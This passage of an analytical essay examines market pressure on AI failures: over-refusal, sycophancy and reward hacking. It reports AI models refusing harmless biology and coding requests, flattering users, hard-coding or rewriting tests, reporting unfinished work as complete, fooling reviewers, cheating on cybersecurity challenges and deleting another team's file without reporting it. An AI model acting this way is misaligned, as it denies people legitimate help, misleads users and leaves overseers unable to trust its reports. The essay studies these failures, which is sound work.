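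Complaints had been turned into a test, and the result was then used to advertise the next product. Anthropic did the same in February 2025, when it announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor, a figure repeated in Blockchain News' *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet Reduces Unnecessary Refusals by 45%*.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company had previously trained its models to answer in full if they judged a request acceptable and to refuse outright if they didn't. Whether they answered therefore depended heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused a blunter question that asked for the same information.

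The new method judges the answer instead. During training, one score s, between 0 and 1, measures how well a reply complies with the safety policy. Another, h, measures how helpful the reply is, counting safe alternatives as well as direct answers. The reward is their product:

reward = h × s.

A complete but clearly dangerous answer has s = 0, so its reward is 0. With invented values of h, a bare refusal (s = 1, h = 0.1) would get a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview (s = 1, h = 0.6) would get 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. If someone asks how car thieves work, for example, it can describe common methods in general terms.

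OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers found GPT-5's reply more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% of o3's. GPT-5 was also stronger in other ways, but two models that differed only in their safety training produced similar results, with helpfulness win rates of 53% and 30% and little difference in safety.

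Other research supports the commercial case for partial answers. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Partial answers may, however, make needless caution harder to notice. A chemist would recognize a flat refusal but might not realize that the model had left a harmless detail out of a general answer.

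### Old tests and a harder one

Many researchers still measure over-refusal with XSTest and OR-Bench, a larger set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. A separate model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies with either refusal label.

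*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal sets leave little room for improvement. Vendors have largely fixed the mistakes that these older sets capture.

Specialists still meet far more refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on 36 biology research prompts, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the 12 benign prompts 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. Twelve prompts are a small sample, and refusal rates can depend heavily on wording. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all 36 prompts in their original form and 86.7% under one alternative framing. A low refusal rate also doesn't prove good judgment. Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6% of the original prompts, so it answered nearly all of the 24 outside the benign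 group.

### Claude Fable 5 and the question about mitochondria

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards it knew would catch harmless requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened every request. If a classifier detected a topic such as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions and argued that an answer from Opus was far better than an outright refusal.

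Users began posting examples almost immediately. One report was headlined *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Silicon Canals noted that journalists had seen the question "What are mitochondria" go to Opus, along with questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. The software developer Addy Osmani's favorite example was a question about the model's favorite lobe-finned fish. Text that the user never typed may have triggered some blocks that looked absurd. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories and files.

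*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model, and the classifiers blocked 43. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The product could therefore have been nearly useless for a biology teacher even though blocks affected less than 5% of sessions on average.

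The refusals also made it harder for buyers to compare Fable 5 with its rivals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus.

Anthropic planned one invisible safeguard, which would give worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that seemed aimed at developing a rival advanced model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. But it had disclosed the plan in the model's technical documentation, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling it "appalling" and the former White House adviser Dean Ball calling it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon apologized and made the safeguard visible, telling Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".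 In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that visible safeguards are easier to get around, so keeping them robust would mean blocking more harmless requests for a while.

The biology filter took longer to fix. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch so that it could release the model for other uses. It had since retrained the classifier on rules rewritten with expert advice, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly got through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still did not. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also gave a figure of 85% when Fable 5.1 came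 out in September, possibly for the same improvement.

### What a vendor hears about its filter

Suppose users send a model 1 million requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the vendor can choose between two settings of its safety filter. The figures are invented.

| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | about 5,000 (0.5%) | 1 (10%) |
| Looser | about 1,000 (0.1%) | 4 (40%) |

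Nearly everyone blocked by either filter is innocent. The strict one stops about 5,009 requests, and only 9 of them are dangerous. If each request comes from a different person, switching to the looser filter spares 4,000 customers a wrongful refusal, and the vendor will see the difference within days in its complaints and usage figures. It may never learn about the three additional dangerous requests that the looser filter lets through. The senders got what they wanted, and any victims, for example of a cyberattack, may not know that a model was involved.

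The vendor can therefore make more money with the worse filter. Suppose each needless block wastes $1 of a user's time and costs the vendor $0.10 in lost business, while each harmful request the filter misses does $10,000 of harm. If there is a 1% chance that the harm is traced to the vendor and it has to pay for all of it, each miss costs the vendor $100 on average. With 4,000 fewer needless blocks and three more misses, the looser filter saves the vendor $400 in lost business and adds $300 in expected penalties, so the vendor gains $100. Users save $4,000 of their time, but the victims suffer an extra $30,000 of harm.

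Complaints also supply data for improving the filter, but only on requests it wrongly blocked. Anthropic asked Fable 5 users to click a thumbs-down button or file an appeal when a classifier blocked them by mistake, and said these reports would help it tune the system. People harmed by another user's request have no similar way to report that the classifier should have blocked it.

A better filter can block fewer harmless requests and miss fewer dangerous ones at the same time. Information about the user can also help, and Anthropic says it considers "account trust signals" for its Opus 5 and 5.5 models. According to Anthropic, the new biology classifier was better at telling harmless requests from risky ones and would still generally stop the risky ones. But the announcement included a figure for the reduction in blocks and none for missed dangerous requests. Customers could ask about mitochondria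 again to confirm the improvement they cared about, but they had no comparable way to check whether the classifier missed more dangerous requests.

### When harmful answers become public

Vendors also have commercial reasons to be strict. A bank would not want its help desk to explain money laundering, and a journalist who obtained such an answer could embarrass both the bank and its vendor. Governments can do far more damage than such embarrassment. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

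The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that the technique had enabled only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. If so, Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best public model over a bypass that had done little or no harm. The penalty was large because competent people looked for a weakness and told the government, whereas criminals would have kept it to themselves. Avianca's lawyers similarly looked up the fictitious cases and told the judge.

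Fear of misuse had shaped the product even before the order. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who slips slightly past the filter still gets nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, although it expected this to frustrate users. A vendor that responded only to complaints would not have enlarged the margin.

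Anthropic's response to the order made over-refusal worse. It added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) noted that the company admitted the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. it-daily's *False Positives* reported that programmers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, because words such as "hook" and "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in Rust, could trigger a block. In some cases Fable 5 passed the job to Opus when asked only to scan a program for unused lines.

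## Sycophancy, a failure that users notice only when it is extreme

Users usually like flattery, unlike needless refusals, which annoy them. A sycophantic answer can therefore fail users and still leave them satisfied with the vendor. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within a week of its release.

### The update of April 25

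OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025, and complaints started right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that ChatGPT gave people lavish, unearned praise. When one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

OpenAI spent the weekend studying usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, as a quick remedy. On Monday, April 28, it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That week OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, and then a fuller one, *Expanding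 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

Market feedback worked quickly here because users saw the flattery immediately, knew whose product it was and complained in public. But OpenAI removed only the most extreme sycophancy. It went back to a version from late March. Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding.

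### How users' ratings entered training

After a model has learned from text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people give it to correct answers and also to merely pleasant ones. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

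A small increase in the weight on user approval can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. In an invented example, the honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if approval counts for 20% of the total reward, but loses by 0.72 to 0.68 if approval counts for 40%. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than one third.

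Researchers disagree about how much users' preferences contribute to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared several open models at successive stages of training and concluded that training on preferences plays only a secondary role. It also points out that blaming preferences shifts responsibility to users, when developers choose the training and profit from the extra engagement. Even if the ratings only amplify an existing tendency, a vendor that wants to remove it has to work against something its customers reward.

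### Why the tests looked good

Before a launch, OpenAI runs what it calls offline evaluations, which test a new model on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as math and coding. The results generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with other people's. Users preferred the update, which staff called HH, to the other candidates and were more likely to come back every day. But the test relied on user approval, as the training had, so it could not show that approval was a poor guide.

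According to OpenAI, some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees went further, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI still launched the update because users in the A/B tests liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let bad behavior block a launch even when A/B results were good.

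### What people make of an AI that takes their side

HH was an extreme case, but milder sycophancy was already common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

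One writer had hung trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. The Decoder quotes GPT-4o's answer, which praised the writer's intention to clean up and criticized the park. The answer is polite and plausible, so a user who received it would have had little reason to suspect a malfunction.

Some of these answers may reflect a standard that is more lenient than Reddit users' but still reasonable. Leniency does not explain the result of ELEPHANT, another test described in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 48% of cases, the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

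Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an AI reply that told them either that they were in the right or, like the forum, that they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as justified and the others' as unjustified. The table shows how average ratings in the groups given sycophantic replies differed from those in the other groups.

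| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Willingness to repair the conflict included, for example, being ready to apologize. A vendor's own ratings and usage figures measure something like the last four rows, on which the sycophantic version looks like the better product, but they don't measure the first two. Some of the harm also falls on the friend or relative who never gets an apology and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

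Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people to the version they published in *Science* under the same title. They told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the sycophantic reply swayed them just as much as it swayed the others. Across all three experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality.

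These experiments compared an AI that took the participant's side with one that took the other side, so they do not show how a neutral adviser would have fared. They also measured whether people said they would return, which is weaker evidence than the daily return rates that favored HH, although the two results agree.

### Noticing and minding

Some users do not notice sycophancy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to a critical AI. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased.

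Other users can tell that an AI is agreeable and choose it for that reason. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled versions of the same model, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. These participants tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it had given the most useful advice.

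A warning label might help people who haven't noticed the flattery, but it would do little for those who have noticed and don't mind. None of the four measures distinguishes between these groups. Sycophancy can be frequent, easy to notice and easy to trace, and still earn the vendor money. The loss per failure, l, in the penalty formula then becomes a gain. Unnoticed flattery can also earn money by making people return, although the formula treats it as costing the vendor nothing.

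Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer loses the vendor 5 cents of business if it annoys the reader and earns 1 cent if it doesn't. If 5% of flattering answers annoy their readers, the vendor gains an average of 0.7 cents per answer. If 60% do, it loses 2.6 cents. Flattery is profitable as long as it annoys fewer than one reader in six, so a vendor guided by these figures would tone it down after a scandal but have no reason to get rid of it.

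### Protests over the loss of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found the new model cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

The April complaints had led OpenAI to make ChatGPT less flattering, but customers were now pressing it to reverse course. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

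On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. PiunikaWeb (2026) described plans for demonstrations at the company's San Francisco headquarters, and the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users tried to build their own replacements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These people knew the model well, and many wanted it for the warmth that others criticized.

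They were a small minority. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that figure understates its popularity among the paying subscribers who could choose it. The company also said these users' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth and sycophancy are different but hard to separate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes tests in which researchers added a wrong belief to a question and checked whether the model adopted it. Models trained to be warmer could become more likely to do so.

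OpenAI also faced legal costs. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had already found nearly 50 people who went through such a crisis while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. In these cases, someone other than the user could notice the harm and trace it to OpenAI. For example, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company that August. Milder harms, such as a chatbot talking someone out of apologizing, are unlikely to lead to lawsuits.

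### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Moderate sycophancy has since fallen for at least one vendor. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier checked whether the model was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure and kept its praise in proportion. It found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships, 38% of those about spirituality and 18% of those in which users argued with the model.

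Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations that imitated how people push back when discussing relationships, and trained new models on them. A separate copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles, so users' approval did not decide the score. To test the new models, Anthropic gave them real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had them continue from the middle. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and it improved on other subjects too.

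The classifier was itself a Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The 9% cannot be compared with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found, because the user was probably wrong in every post they used. It is also unclear whether public anger over HH contributed much to the decline. Anthropic was testing for sycophancy three years before that episode and found the problem in relationship advice by searching its own data.

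### Whether users correct themselves in the long run

Flattery might please people at first but disappoint them later, which would eventually hurt vendors. OpenAI seemed to have this in mind when it promised, after the rollback, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the idea over three weeks with 1,364 people. Most had 12 conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest used no AI. The conversations covered topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the agreeable AI felt more understood as the weeks went by, and they consistently rated their conversations more helpful than people with the other AIs did. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not drop out at a higher rate, although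 all participants were paid to stay. There was no sign that they became disappointed with the AI, though that may take longer than three weeks.

The evidence of regret is better for people who act on what a chatbot tells them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, and sycophancy was only one of the causes. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. But according to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, ratings were poor once users had acted on the advice.

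One group of about 50 users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, and many regretted it immediately. Another group of about 50 had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most went on believing. Long-run judgment therefore seems to work when the consequences arrive quickly and the user recognizes them, as with an angry reply to a text message. A user who still believes in the conspiracy will probably blame the conspirators for the damage.

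Business buyers have a stronger reason to object. A company that uses a model to check contracts loses money if the model agrees with its employees' mistakes, and it can test for this because the questions have right answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* mentions an experiment in which researchers replied "Are you sure?" to the answers of ten models, and all ten then performed worse. A buyer could run the same test on rival products before buying. As with hallucination, a vendor could then charge more for a model that did better.

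Evidence that companies choose models this way is scarce, and some deployers want the opposite. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, and many of its customers fell in love with them. The two companies eventually stopped working together after OpenAI's staff debated emotional manipulation. A deployer that sells companionship has little reason to pay for a model that disagrees with its customers more often.

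## Reward hacking in coding work, from tricks that users caught to shortcuts that pass review

A company that buys a model to write software seems well placed to judge it, since it can run the program and see what happens. Programmers usually check new code with tests, which are small programs that feed it a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. In an invented example, an online shop needs a function that works out 8% sales tax, and its only test checks that the tax on a $100 order is $8. A model can pass the test with this:

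```
def sales_tax(price):
    return 8
```

The function ignores the price, so it charges $8 on a $250 order when the tax should be $20. The customer has no reason to complain, and the shop may not discover the shortfall until its accountant adds up the quarter's sales. But a programmer who opened the file would see the trick in seconds, because the correct line is just `return price * 0.08`.

Anthropic calls this hard-coding. In a passage that Taucher (2025) quoted on a programmers' forum, Anthropic uses "special-casing" for code that handles the tested inputs but is not general enough to do the job. Both are common forms of reward hacking in software.

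NIST, the US standards agency, links reward hacking to reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to train models on complex work such as programming. This training rewards the model for passing tests, however it passes them. Suppose honest work on a hard task passes 20% of the time. A hard-coded answer always passes, but the developer catches 60% of such answers and gives them no reward. Hard-coding then earns a reward 40% of the time, twice as often as honest work, so training strengthens it. On an easy task, where honest work passes 95% of the time, the same checks would be enough for training to favor honest work.

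### What Anthropic and its users noticed

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the technical document for a model released in February 2025, describes this behavior in programming tools such as the company's Claude Code. The model usually returned the expected test values directly, and sometimes rewrote the tests to match its faulty output. It tended to do this after several attempts at a proper solution had failed, for example when the tests contradicted one another.

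Anthropic found the special-casing in its own evaluations. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. The company therefore knew about it at launch, before most customers could complain.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks especially prone to them. One way to measure such progress is to give models coding tasks that have no legitimate solution, so that any pass must be a hack. Anthropic (2025) later corrected the figures it had published for the new models on a test of this kind. Customers could hardly have spotted the error, because they see only their own tasks, most of which can be solved legitimately.

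Users catch some tricks. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them into overlapping categories. It labeled 217 as reward hacking, 45 as tampering with tests, 1,566 as going beyond instructions and 622 as destructive actions. Destructive actions may be more common than reward hacking, but users are also more likely to notice missing files than a test that passed for the wrong reason.

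### Work that only looks finished

Newer models have taken subtler shortcuts. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is one researcher's account of giving long, difficult jobs to Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly stopped early and reported that it had finished. It listed everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and omitted or played down the rest. It tended to skip the harder parts, where it was not immediately obvious whether the work was complete.

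In one job the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they checked code that had not changed. The model's summary described the change as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The researcher found in a quick spot check that the conversion didn't work.

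Another job ran several copies of a model in parallel to raise a score, and one copy cheated blatantly. The model that merged their work described the differences but did not clearly flag the cheating, so the researcher wasted time refining a result that depended on it. When asked directly, the merging model immediately answered that there had been cheating. Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task.

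The researcher tried using separate copies of the model as reviewers. This helped, but the reviewers also read the first model's write-up and often believed it. They were occasionally fooled even when the researcher had told them to look for the exact type of cheating that had occurred. Models that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. A good review could also be a poor sign of progress, because runs that cheated looked better than the others while achieving less.

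Review can therefore change the kind of shortcut that reaches the customer as well as the number. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts, 80 crude and 20 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the crude ones but only 20% of the subtle ones. Of the 24 that get through, 16 are subtle. Subtle shortcuts have risen from a fifth of the total to two-thirds, so the customer's own inspection will probably catch a smaller share than the reviewers did.

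These are one person's impressions, and the researcher warns that the work was untypical. The tasks were often hard to check and at the limit of what the models could do, and agents worked on them for long periods without supervision. A programmer who works closely with a model on ordinary software should see far less of this. It is also unclear whether Opus 4.6 was more prone to cheating than Opus 4.5, as it seemed to be, because the researcher began assigning harder tasks at around the same time.

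The researcher gave a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. Both forecasts concern work that would be similarly demanding for the models available by then. The researcher was more pessimistic about work that even experts find hard to judge, partly because they doubted that commercial pressure would reach it.

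Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations that April. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's results, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20% when the prompt told it not to. The summary describes these rates as lower than those of all previous models, but the Redwood researcher considered the 20% similar to earlier results and somewhat alarming, since Anthropic had presumably been trying to reduce it.

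### How the search affects the count

Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on how thoroughly someone checks for it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The tests used three sets of instructions, and Kouremetis examined all 1,518 records individually. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the files that ran the test.

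An earlier NIST audit found cheating in 0.3% of the records from Cybench, a well-known set of such challenges. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because NIST counted failed attempts as well as successes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that less thorough audits missed a lot of cheating.

The cheating also made the models look more capable. On average they passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. A buyer who compared the raw scores could have chosen a model that was only better at cheating. Warning the models that cheating would mean automatic failure cut Kouremetis's measure of their tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the methods shifted from searching the web to probing the test's computer systems.

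Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, used a language model to search records of its own cybersecurity tests for actions that broke the rules. It treats the rates it found as minimums because the search may have missed some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models tested had cheated, and that when researchers asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. In the Redwood researcher's experience, a direct question usually produced an accurate answer. Both can be true, because a model can describe what it did correctly and still treat it as acceptable.

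The Institute warns that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect and do more harm, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. So far, people who look carefully can still find most of the evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by evaluators of AI models, includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. But none of the agents on the list managed to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so routine monitoring, if in place, could have caught every incident.

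### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison of 20 models for buyers. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated on what the company describes as ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

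| Model | Vendor | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers most of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

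Vendors sell all these models side by side, even though buyers who could see every instance of cheating would easily tell the best from the worst. At Gray Swan's rates, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have a more than 99.9% chance of cheating at least once in ten jobs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 92% chance of completing all ten without cheating. By contrast, it takes thousands of uses to tell apart two products that hallucinate 1% and 2% of the time.

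Customers' jobs may offer fewer openings for cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios do. Someone who uses a model to answer questions or summarise emails gives it no test to game. Some buyers may know that a model cuts corners but accept it because the model is fast and cheap, the main attractions of Google's Flash line. A more troubling explanation is that the cheating happens in real work and buyers miss it. If they noticed only one case in fifty, a cheating rate of 62.8% would appear to them as about 1.3%.

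The table cannot show which explanation matters most. Finding out would take sales figures for each model by type of work and an independent audit of what the models did in customers' systems. But the table does weaken the idea that competition has already driven models that cheat heavily out of the market. At most, competition may have driven them out of jobs where buyers check the results.

A vendor's name is also a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. In Klein and Leffler's theory, the threat of losing later sales keeps firms honest. That loss would be smaller if customers judged each model separately, but if they relied on the vendor's name, they would often misjudge a particular model.

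Published rates could change buyers' behavior, as imperfect ratings helped people choose among good and bad AI systems in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, Gray Swan cofounder Zico Kolter hopes that vendors will compete on safety as well as capability. It is too early to say whether they will. The figures also can't show whether the Redwood researcher's forecasts are right, because those run until April 2027 and concern much harder work. The low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are at least consistent with rapid improvement on failures that a tester can define and count.

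### Shortcuts that turn up months later

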